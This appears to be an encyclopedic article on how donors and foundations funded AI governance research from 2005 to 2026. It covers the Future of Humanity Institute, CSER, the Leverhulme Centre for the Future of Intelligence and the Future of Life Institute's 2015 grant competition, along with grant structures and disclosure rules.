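# Philanthropic funding of AI governance research, 2005 to 2026

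## What AI governance research is and how donors pay for it

AI governance research studies the norms, policies, laws and institutions that affect the outcomes of building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Private donors and foundations paid for much of it before governments took an interest. The earliest donors supported small institutes at Oxford and Cambridge, and by 2026 they had been joined by donors whose fortunes came from shares in AI companies. The recipients include university centres, think tanks and individual scholars, and they study such different questions that examples explain the field better than a definition.

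Research on American chip export controls is one example. The US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how many chips reached China anyway. On the export side, its analysts added up the missing chips in indictments and press reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market vendors by the volume each one sells. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 chips, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Combining the two methods gave a median of 660,000. That total would be roughly a third of China's computing power for AI. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mostly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected.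 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the rules depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, but give them no way to do so.

American courts use the COMPAS program to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend, both before trial and at sentencing. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, audited the program in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters compared pretrial scores from one Florida county with what the defendants did over the next two years. Among those with no new recorded offence, the software had put 45 percent of Black defendants in the higher-risk categories, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. According to *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (2017), the program's maker, Northpointe, replied that the right test was predictive accuracy, which was the same for both groups.

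Both sides' arithmetic was right. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, as measured by new arrests. A score that is about equally reliable for two such groups will tend to produce more false alarms in the group with more arrests. Which kind of error matters more is a question for law and politics. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia. Judges who used risk scores gave low-risk offenders markedly less jail time, but they also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

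Other researchers design new institutions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, among other things, an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Critics of the idea had objected that states do not agree on the risk, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA is itself a failure. Part of the paper's answer is that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the 193 UN member states now belong to it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that many scholars think copying any single existing institution would be a mistake.

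AI governance research is a separate field from technical safety research. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), an early research agenda from Oxford, distinguishes the technical question of how to build AI from the study of the institutions in which people build and use it. For example, training a model to refuse to help with a weapon is safety work, while working out who may inspect the model, and what happens to a company that refuses inspection, is governance research. Governance research can still be highly technical. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) includes methods for verifying a chip's location, because these help a regulator enforce a rule and do not directly make any AI system safer.

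Some definitions cover more than research. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) refers to the "study or practice" of governing AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, by Open Philanthropy, one of the field's largest funders, covers both research and efforts to get companies and governments to adopt good ideas. A total for AI governance funding can therefore include a grant that pays only for advising officials.

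### Why the field needed donors

AI companies have money and expertise, but they also sell the product that the rules would govern, so readers have reason to distrust studies of regulation that these companies fund. Academic funders prefer topics with a track record and an established discipline, and AI governance began with neither. *Governing the AI Revolution*, CISAC's announcement of a talk by Dafoe at Stanford, says that the work "must draw on the full body of social science and policy expertise", so it does not belong to any one department. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that early donors to work on extreme AI risks had to back people who lacked the usual signs of credibility, because there was no specialised curriculum, university programme or credential.

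Dafoe called scholarly attention to the subject "negligible" in 2018. He gave an economic reason for the gap, arguing that markets are less likely to deal with the harms from advanced AI because those harms may fall on people in other countries and later generations. He was writing partly for philanthropists who already gave priority to extreme risks, and his claim of neglect best fits research on those risks. Research on bias and transparency could draw on established disciplines such as philosophy and sociology, and according to Campos and Schiff it was unusually successful at winning policymakers' attention.

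Donors had paid for policy research on a dangerous technology before. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force that reported on control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where the report's authors briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced the law behind a programme that had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy cites the case as an inspiration for its own grants, but it is a single success chosen by a funder. According to a footnote in Open Philanthropy's account, one of the report's authors later recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so it is hard to know how much the report changed.

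Donors to AI governance have different worries. Some fear catastrophic risk, meaning global harm, up to human extinction. Others see AI chiefly as a matter of national security and rivalry with China, the concern behind *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from CNAS, a Washington think tank. Funders who care most about ethics and rights support work on discrimination, surveillance and who is accountable for a machine's decisions.

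Much of the money for work on catastrophic risk has come through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Many of its members also accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. On that view, even a small reduction in the chance of extinction is very valuable because so many future lives depend on it. Open Philanthropy gives longtermism as its reason for concentrating on "transformative AI", its term for AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It also funds people with no interest in transformative AI if it expects their work to help, so a grant is better evidence of the donor's concerns than of the researcher's. The same research can also serve donors with different concerns, as a count of smuggled chips is useful both to a donor worried about China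 and to one worried about extinction.

### Who gives, who decides and what becomes public

An endowed foundation, such as the Hewlett Foundation in California, makes grants from a fortune that someone gave it, often long ago. Its board sets the direction and the budget, and salaried programme officers look for grants that fit. US law classes it as a private foundation, which makes it fairly easy to monitor. According to Gibbons (2022), the two main rules are that a private foundation must disclose all its recipients every year and that it must pay out five percent of its assets. A foundation that pays out too little owes a 30 percent tax on the shortfall, and a further 100 percent if it does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice (US Internal Revenue Service, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*).

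A private foundation's yearly tax return, Form 990-PF, contains what the Hewlett Foundation describes as "a complete list of grants awarded". Anyone may ask for the last three years of returns, as the Council on Foundations' *Public Disclosure of Form 990-PF* explains. Under the IRS instructions for 2025, a foundation must also report anyone who gives it $5,000 or more in a year. The IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications* notes that private foundations, unlike most other tax-exempt bodies, must include those names in the public copy.

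A living donor may prefer to hire advisers. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna do this through Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Before the change, Open Philanthropy stated that the couple accounted for most of its grantmaking and covered its running costs. Its staff investigate and recommend grants, and other bodies pay for them. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists the couple's Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, a public charity and a social welfare organisation among the payers. Most of the staff work for two entities that make no grants. The couple help govern both these entities and the foundation. Tuna chairs the boards of the two entities, and Moskovitz is a member of both. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists Tuna, Moskovitz and an investment adviser as the foundation's three board members.

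The information available to the public depends on which of these bodies makes the grant. Good Ventures files a foundation tax return that lists all its grants but omits whatever the couple give by other routes. Open Philanthropy has also published the size of its grants and the reasons for them, though the foundation rules don't require a donor's adviser to explain its reasons.

The trustees of a British charitable trust, such as the Leverhulme Trust, decide what to fund under the terms the founder set. Trustees in England and Wales send an annual report and accounts to the Charity Commission, the regulator, which publishes them online. British law does not require a trust to pay out a fixed percentage each year.

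Donor-advised funds are the least transparent channel. The donor gives money to a charity called a sponsoring organisation, which holds it in a separate account. In an IRS example, a donor contributes $1,000,000, deducts all of it from that year's taxable income, and advises in later years on where it should go. The sponsor has legal control and may disregard the advice, but nearly always follows it. Leff (2025), in *Donor-Advised Funds Regulation*, puts the assets in such funds at a record $326 billion in 2023. The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* notes that no payout rule applies to them. Defenders answer that the funds together pay out around 20 percent a year. However, almost 40 percent of accounts pay nothing in a given year, according to Ohio State University's *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*. The same article says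 that the public, the recipient and even the tax authority have no sure way of knowing who supplied the money behind a grant.

Donors to a regranting fund give to an intermediary, and a committee or a few chosen individuals pick the final recipients. This suits donors who have no staff and recipients who need small sums quickly. Many such funds operate within a public charity, which must report its larger grants to American organisations but may keep its donors' names from the public.

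### What the terms of a grant change

A recipient can use a general support grant for anything within its mission, but must use a restricted grant for a named project, person or purpose. This affects how much an outsider can learn about what a grant paid for, as shown by Open Philanthropy's list of the 37 grants it made from 2015 to 2020 with AI governance at least partly in mind. Eleven entries include a researcher's name, and two of these are for Dafoe, at Yale in 2017 and at Oxford in 2018. When the recipient has a wider mission, it is harder to tell how much of a grant supported AI governance, because the same money could pay for technical research or work on other risks. Open Philanthropy estimated that less than 90 percent of the money supported AI governance for 15 of the 37 grants, and less than 35 percent for 11 of those 15. It described these figures as "just guesses".

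Universities charge overhead, a percentage added to a project's direct costs, to pay for buildings, libraries, lawyers and payroll. Many private foundations cap overhead well below the rate that US government agencies pay. A group that is not a legal entity can receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that manages the money for a fee.

Suppose a donor sets aside $1 million for a university centre on AI governance, and each researcher there costs $150,000 a year in pay and benefits. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for a real grant. The last row shows what would happen if the researchers left the university to work under a fiscal sponsor.

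| Terms | Overhead or fee | Left for the work | Years of one researcher's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| University overhead at 10 percent of direct costs | $91,000 | $909,000 | 6.1 |
| University overhead at 50 percent of direct costs | $333,000 | $667,000 | 4.4 |
| Fiscal sponsor that takes 8 percent of the grant | $80,000 | $920,000 | 6.1 |

The higher overhead rate takes money that could have paid a researcher for more than a year and a half, but that money helps pay for the offices. A university that accepts 10 percent overhead must cover the rest of its costs from other sources, and may start charging the centre rent. The group under a fiscal sponsor has the most money left, but must also pay for its own desks and insurance and can no longer put the university's name on its reports.

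The length of a grant affects who will take the job. At the lower overhead rate, the grant could employ six people for one year or two people for three. Recruitment can take months and few good scholars will move house for a one-year contract, so a one-year grant tends to pay for people who are already there, or for commissioned papers and workshops. Three years is long enough for a newcomer to learn the subject, publish and look for the next job, but the donor cannot easily withdraw if the work disappoints.

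If the donor restricts the money to research on chip export controls and the government drops the controls in the second year, the centre has to ask the donor for permission before it moves its two researchers to something else. With general support, the director could move them without asking. General support can also pay the director and the administrator, whom project grants often leave out. But a restriction can change less than it appears to. If the centre was already spending $300,000 a year of its own on chip research, it can use the grant for that work and spend the $300,000 on an audit of sentencing software. The donor's report will accurately show a million dollars' worth of research on export controls, but the centre will have done no more of that research than it would have done without the grant.

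## The first institutes: technology donors and British trusts, 2005 to 2016

In 2005 the computing entrepreneur James Martin gave the University of Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift it had received. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Nick Bostrom, a young philosopher at Oxford, learned that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his own case to the university's fundraising office. A small part of the gift funded the new Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), with Bostrom as director and enough money to employ a few people for three years.

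Two institutes at Cambridge followed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in 2012. The Leverhulme Trust then paid for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. FHI and CSER studied existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential, and AI was only one of the possible causes they examined. Still, they gave some of the first AI governance researchers jobs at famous universities when few academic funders would consider the subject.

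### The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford

Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first recruits, later wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). The report puts Martin's first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012, which is less than £200,000 a year and less than 2 percent of what Martin gave the university. In its early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director.

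The Oxford team took on other people's projects to cover their costs. From 2006 to 2008 the EU funded them to work on ENHANCE, a study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement, the use of drugs or technology to raise people's abilities above the normal range. The Oxford team's part covered memory, attention and other mental abilities. They wrote the papers the project required and tried to protect some time for the questions they thought more important.

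ENHANCE was only partly a distraction, since enhancement was one of the institute's own early interests. But Sandberg quotes a comment from the period that describes a wider problem. Without enough private money, the staff had "to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work to win them. That work might then put off private donors. Academic expectations also affected hiring, because outside professors sat on the institute's appointment panels and wanted research they could recognise. The small team produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, though it wrote some of them mainly to satisfy a grant.

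By 2010 the staff had begun to wind down the work on enhancement. The Oxford school that Martin had endowed then made a second large grant, £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, for research on long-range technological change. A private donor added £225,000. In those years Bostrom finished *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. It had started as one chapter of a book on existential risk. The same programme supported Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that automation might threaten 47 percent of jobs. Neither was an obvious result to promise in a grant application.

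The reinsurance company Amlin paid FHI £900,000 between 2013 and 2016 to study the risk of insurers relying on the same few complicated models of natural catastrophes. An error in one model could hurt the whole industry at once. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit", and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

The investor Alexander Tamas paid for an initiative on AI safety. Sandberg's report does not give the sum, but it must have been less than £1 million, because private individuals together gave FHI less than that before 2016. The report attributes 60 percent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 to Martin's school, 20 percent to Amlin and 20 percent to private donors. These shares omit ENHANCE and all other research grants, so FHI's income was higher and its dependence on Martin lower than they suggest.

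Funding became easier to find after *Superintelligence*. In 2015, FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, and the European Research Council (ERC) awarded a €2 million grant for work on decisions under extreme uncertainty. By early 2017 the institute was spending about £1 million a year. Most of its income came from academic grants, which came in large, unpredictable amounts.

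Open Philanthropy's first general grant to the institute was meant to deal with that unpredictability. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), the grant was £1,620,452, and FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves. This would raise its unrestricted reserves from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's spending. The director could then offer someone a job before hearing whether a grant application had succeeded, or keep a researcher on between two grants.

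Open Philanthropy had doubts about how much its grant would add. Much of FHI's most influential work was Bostrom's own, and he already had funding and gave junior researchers little guidance, so doubling the budget might produce much less than double the useful research. Open Philanthropy also thought the institute had little experience of policy work and limited technical knowledge of machine learning. It made the grant anyway, partly because it knew of no other group with a comparable record on strategic questions about advanced AI.

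Open Philanthropy made a much larger commitment in July 2018. Its separate page on the new awards, *Future of Humanity Institute*, gives a total of up to £13,428,434 over three years, close to the £13.3 million in Sandberg's report. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this by January 2021, and the rest depended on successful hiring. Sandberg describes the money as unrestricted, but Open Philanthropy says it was for AI, biosecurity and broad questions of strategy, with the largest parts going to a training programme for young researchers, the biosecurity team and the institute's programme on AI governance.

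FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. It had outgrown the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Starting in 2020, the faculty stopped FHI from raising money or hiring, apart from occasional negotiated exceptions. Open Philanthropy's 2018 donation was the largest in the faculty's history at the time, but much of it remained unspent, partly because the faculty had too few administrators to process new appointments even before the freeze. Published grant totals for FHI therefore overstate how much research the money funded.

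FHI also lost new funding because of the freeze. Jan Kulveit had led a project there that forecast the first wave of Covid-19, and he wanted to expand it worldwide. A philanthropic funder offered to pay, but according to Ough, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the team would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. On another occasion, staff counted 308 emails between when a small grant was approved and when they could spend it.

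Former staff told Ough they believed the restrictions were designed to throttle their work. Other evidence suggests the institute was partly to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator there, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had designed the training programme, resigned in August 2021 and criticised Bostrom in his resignation letter for putting research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty's side is harder to judge, because its chair declined to comment and Oxford gave only a short statement. Most of the detail comes from FHI's own people, and the magazine that published Ough's account receives money from Open Philanthropy. But the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty, stayed open after FHI closed, so the faculty's rules alone probably do not explain the closure.

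At FHI's request, its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, asked Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that the university took this badly. Open Philanthropy also recommended $3,121,861 in 2021 for two years of programmes for early-career researchers, and $400,000 for administration, which it sent through a separate charity instead of the university. More money could not solve the problem, because the university still had to approve every job. The AI governance team left in 2021 and became an independent organisation. Senior staff considered taking the rest of FHI out of Oxford as well, but they were reluctant to give up the university's name.

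In January 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated a racist email from 1996 and Bostrom's apology for it. It ended the investigation in August after accepting that the apology was sincere and that Bostrom did not hold racist views. Later that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of capacity to manage the institute and denied any connection with the email, and nobody attributed the closure to a shortage of donors.

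### The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees announced CSER in November 2012. The launch attracted wide attention, but the centre had no premises or long-term funding. Tallinn provided seed money to keep it going until it could win larger grants. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* calls the gift "generous" but doesn't give a figure.

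The gift paid for lectures, workshops, publicity and staff time for writing grant applications. It also paid FHI for part of Ó hÉigeartaigh's time, so that he could manage the new centre from Oxford, and FHI used that money to hire part-time help in his place. CRASSH, Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, hosted CSER and gave it administrative support.

In January 2013 the founders submitted their first large application, asking the ERC to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The grant would have paid for the centre's first full research team. Bostrom and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta joined the bid. It passed the first two rounds, and the decision came at the end of the year. CSER reported that the ERC had ranked the bid highly but rejected it in the final round.

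Two more donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, helped keep the centre going for another year. Wage worked in finance and was a member of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that gives careers advice. Elenowitz ran a New York network of startup investors and had previously worked with Cambridge's fundraising office. Their money again went mostly on events, publicity and grant applications, so CSER still had no research programme of its own.

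That changed in October 2015, almost three years after the launch. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* records a three-year grant of $2,744,668, with Price as director. The foundation made a second three-year grant in December 2019, under Rees. *A Science of Global Risk* describes the earlier project as a pilot for the new one, which was to forecast global risks, model the connections between them and design policies to manage them. The new project covered pandemics and biodiversity loss as much as the malicious use of AI. Neither grant should be counted in full as funding for AI governance.

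### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

CSER's largest fundraising success produced a separate institute. On 10 December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust announced a competition for new research centres, each eligible for up to £10 million over ten years. The trust wanted "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" that might transform the understanding of an important topic (Leverhulme Trust, *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, 2015). People at Cambridge proposed research on AI, which the trust hadn't asked for.

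Each British university could lead only one bid, so researchers had to compete with their own colleagues first. Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a blog post by a research officer who ran one university's internal contest, describes the process. Academics had a month and a half to write a three-page outline. Ten groups submitted one, and a panel from across the faculties had to compare unrelated subjects and guess what the trust would like. When one academic asked what "disruptive thinking" meant, the research officer telephoned the trust. The staff seemed surprised by the question and said it was "something out of the ordinary". The panel chose one proposal, and the other nine groups received rejection letters.

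Cambridge's entry came from CSER and CRASSH, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's executive director, helped develop it. In December 2015 the trust announced that it had chosen the Cambridge centre and three others, which studied forensic science, new materials and climate change. The Cambridge centre had partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. The Oxford partner was FHI, and Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) quotes Bostrom as expecting the award to let FHI expand its own research.

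CSER had concentrated on catastrophic risk from AI and on superintelligence, but the new centre was to have a wider agenda. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the centre would keep the long-term safe development of AI at its core while also taking up nearer problems such as lethal autonomous weapons. In the press release, he spoke of placing CSER's concerns "in a broader context".

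The competition's rules are one likely explanation. According to Fundermental, a winning centre had to be unlike any existing centre in the world, and Cambridge and Oxford already had institutes for existential risk. The trust also expected a centre to bring several disciplines together, and a proposal that covered weapons and responsible development as well as superintelligence gave more disciplines a role. However, the applicants did not publicly give this reason, and they may simply have thought the wider agenda better.

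The mix of research became more varied after the centre opened in October 2016. Price, in *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, describes ten projects, most of them shared between institutions. One studied how to align AI reliably with human values, a problem that also concerned people who feared catastrophe. Others covered fair and understandable machine-learning systems, AI and democracy, and the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The trust had introduced the centre to its readers as one for the "long-term impacts of artificial intelligence" (Leverhulme Trust, 2016), but it evidently funded much other work too.

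The people who won the award valued its length as much as its size. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected about ten new postdoctoral posts across several universities, and he argued that ten years of funding would let talented people expect "lasting careers" in the subject. Someone who joined FHI in 2006 had no such assurance, because the institute had money for only three years.

Oxford Faculty of Law's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* sets out the trust's rules for the next competition. At least 75 percent of each grant had to go on research staff and none could go on overhead, so the host university had to provide the offices. Each centre would be reviewed partway through. The trust would not normally make a follow-on grant, so a centre that wanted to continue would have to find other money. If the first four centres accepted similar terms, Cambridge knew from the start that its grant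 would end after ten years.

The grant's ten years, counted from the centre's launch, ended in October 2026. Neither Cambridge nor the trust appears to have announced a renewal or a successor grant by early December. The centre remains open. The University of Cambridge's *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* invites philanthropists and companies to support it, and lists Imperial and Berkeley as partners but no longer Oxford, where FHI has closed. Since November 2023 the centre has belonged to the Institute for Technology and Humanity, together with CSER and a third Cambridge centre. Membership may protect it from the isolation that hurt FHI, but does not fund its researchers' salaries.

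Another Leverhulme competition opens in February 2027. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* confirms that the trust will again accept applications in any discipline, but only one led by each university. Cambridge could propose a new centre on AI, but it could not then lead an application on any other subject.

### Seed gifts and competitive awards compared

The three institutes obtained their first money in very different ways, and it bought different things.

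| | Martin's money for FHI | Tallinn's gift to CSER | Leverhulme Trust's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | £1.3 million from 2006 to 2012 | Seed money for events and part of a manager's time | £10 million over ten years |
| Who chose the project | Martin and the university, after Bostrom made the case | Tallinn, as a co-founder | A university, then the trust |
| Wait for a research team | Months | Almost three years, until the Templeton grant | 28 months from the call to the planned start of research posts |
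| Main limit | Too small to cover the staff's ambitions | Too small for a research programme | No follow-on grant expected |

A single donor can decide quickly. Martin made his gift in 2005, and Sandberg was working at FHI by January 2006. Tallinn's gift also came early, but it could not pay for a research team, and CSER's staff spent much of the next three years asking other people for money. The Leverhulme competition took a year, and the first researchers were not due to start until April 2017, but there would be about ten of them.

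The award was also worth £1 million a year, more than five times the yearly value of Martin's first grant to FHI. But competitions take up the time of applicants who win nothing. At Fundermental's university alone, nine groups wrote outlines that went no further. CSER's founders had spent a year on an unsuccessful bid for ERC funding.

Seed gifts can pay for that kind of risk. No research council would give CSER money to write applications to other funders, but three private donors did. Those donors probably also deserve part of the credit for the Leverhulme Trust's £10 million, since they supported the centre where the proposal took shape. If they deserved all the credit, their gifts would be some of the most productive in the field, but Price and Rees were eminent professors and might have entered the competition without CSER.

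A competitive award also does more for a subject's reputation. The trust's director, Gordon Marshall, called the new centres "our vote-of-confidence in the quality of the UK's outstanding researchers", according to Trinity College, Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures*. A young philosopher could cite that judgment to a sceptical head of department because the trust had no prior commitment to the subject, whereas a gift from Tallinn was mainly evidence of his own worry about existential risk. FHI had to build its reputation through journal papers and eventually a bestseller, and even then many of Oxford's philosophers seem to have thought little of it.

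Donors' and trusts' reputations are an imperfect guide to how much freedom they gave the institutes to set their own agendas. Martin gave Bostrom a very broad brief, although the school that managed the money pressed its institutes to explain how their research could change the world. The small size of the grant restricted FHI more than its terms did, because the staff had to make up the shortfall through ENHANCE and later Amlin. Tallinn co-founded and funded CSER, and helped to guide its manager's work. Cambridge assures donors on its fundraising pages that "our senior academics set the agenda", but the donor's influence at CSER is hard to separate from the academics' because one of the three founders supplied the money.

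The Leverhulme Trust exerted its influence at the application stage. Applicants knew it wanted new, ambitious and interdisciplinary work, and they wrote their proposals to suit. Once funded, the centre could move from superintelligence to democracy or fairness without persuading a donor that each new topic was worth the money.

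## The Future of Life Institute as a grantmaker, from 2015

In 2015, while Cambridge was waiting for the Leverhulme Trust's decision, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new American nonprofit, ran a faster grant competition devoted entirely to AI. FLI held a conference in January and named 37 winners on 1 July. Tallinn had founded it the year before with Max Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute*. It relied on volunteers, and its 2014 income was only $201,329, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

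Two gifts from technology entrepreneurs turned FLI into a major grantmaker. Elon Musk gave $10 million for research in 2015, with a fixed yearly limit. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars, with no conditions. FLI now makes grants and campaigns for limits on AI.

### The 2015 competition

The January conference brought researchers to Puerto Rico to discuss the future of AI. FLI also published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Its signatories included research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft and the founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. According to FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, this agreement among experts persuaded Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, to pay for a research programme.

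FLI offered about $6 million of Musk's gift in a first round and kept the other $4 million for the areas that later looked most promising. It invited proposals for projects by individuals or small teams and for new centres for policy and forecasting. Nearly 300 applicants responded. Expert reviewers assessed the initial proposals, FLI invited the stronger applicants to a second stage, and a panel met in late June to choose the winners. FLI planned to pay them about $7 million over up to three years. FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives a lower total of $6.5 million, perhaps because some awards shrank after the announcement.

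The fullest account of the process is Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Open Philanthropy's staff read applications, talked to applicants and attended the panel meeting because they were considering adding money. The proposals impressed them, but they also described how the rules had affected who applied and how much applicants requested.

Musk's terms required FLI to spread the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. Most applicants wanted the same amount in each year of their project, so three-year projects fitted this rule and shorter ones did not. For example, if the panel had chosen three-year projects costing $1.5 million a year and one-year projects costing $500,000, it would have used the first year's $2 million but left $500,000 unspent in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy helped by looking for short projects that could run longer,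 and many of the applicants it approached agreed to change their schedules.

FLI also capped overhead at 15 percent. It told finalists that a $250,000 grant would therefore pay for as much research as a significantly larger federal one. At 50 percent overhead, the same research would require a grant of about $326,000. But some applicants did not know whether or when to negotiate the cap with their universities.

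In the same email, FLI urged finalists to cut their budgets. It expected "a much higher success rate for $250k projects than for $500k projects", and another large increase for $100,000 projects. Apart from one centre that received $1.5 million, the awards averaged around $150,000.

Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were considering withdrawing because the application took too much work for the money. Those applicants stayed, but some strong teams from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Deep learning, which has driven most AI progress since then, was under-represented among the winners. Open Philanthropy suspected that the pressure on budgets was part of the reason, but it had not spoken to the teams that left. The pressure probably did less harm to governance research, because legal scholars and philosophers need little besides time.

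### Open Philanthropy's top-up and its reservations

Howie Lempel, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, reviewed the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a technical adviser who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. It ultimately gave $1,186,000, which let FLI fund every proposal the panel ranked among the strongest and support short projects without wasting part of Musk's gift.

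Open Philanthropy thought the additional winners would very probably have received nothing from the competition without its money, because Musk's contribution was fixed. It thought some would fairly likely have found other funders. But it wanted the field's first formal competition to go well, and worried that talented researchers might lose interest in the subject if FLI rejected good work.

Its main reservation was that the research might turn out to be useless. It also saw some risk that more attention to AI would lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grants to reduce that risk on balance.

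Other doubts concerned FLI itself. FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on which proposals were good, so it had a reason to make the applications look strong. When Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give, FLI used a poll of reviewers to estimate how many proposals were high-quality. Open Philanthropy's staff then read the proposals and found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate implied. They also thought the schedule was too compressed and that an all-volunteer organisation was somewhat risky. They blamed themselves for a misunderstanding over the press release.

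Open Philanthropy was then part of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and it disclosed many ties between GiveWell's staff and the people involved in the competition:

- Nick Beckstead, who took part in the decision, was a friend and former colleague of Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition for FLI. Beckstead was also a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, on whose behalf applicants submitted two proposals.
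- Five applicants had worked for or been associated with FHI, where Beckstead was a research associate.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a technical research group, was behind two proposals. Its former director worked at GiveWell, and its current director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts.
- One applicant was a friend of several staff members and a paid scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy.

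FLI had similar ties to the largest winner, a joint centre of FHI and CSER that received $1.5 million. Dewey was a research fellow at FHI, and Tallinn, an FLI board member, had co-founded CSER. Open Philanthropy's observers thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had not unduly favoured either mainstream academics or existing AI safety groups. Their view counts in the panel's favour, but they had friends among the applicants, and knowledgeable observers without such friends would have been hard to find in so small a field.

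### What governance researchers received

Most of the winners worked on technical problems. Thomas Dietterich, for example, planned to build systems that detect when a situation is unlike anything in their training and request human help. The awards below begin with the clearest cases of governance research and end with two that are harder to classify.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|
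| Nick Bostrom | Strategic AI Research Centre | $1,500,000 |
| Wendell Wallach | Workshops on responsible development of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Heather Roff | Human control of autonomous weapons | $136,918 |
| Peter Asaro | Legal liability for harm by robots and software | $116,974 |
| Michael Webb | Economic policy during automation | $76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi | A Washington summit on AI and jobs | $69,000 |
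| Katja Grace | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | $49,310 |
| **Total for governance** | | **$2,128,520** |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Priorities for AI safety work (borderline) | $119,670 |
| Seth Baum | Risk analysis of paths to superintelligence (borderline) | $100,000 |

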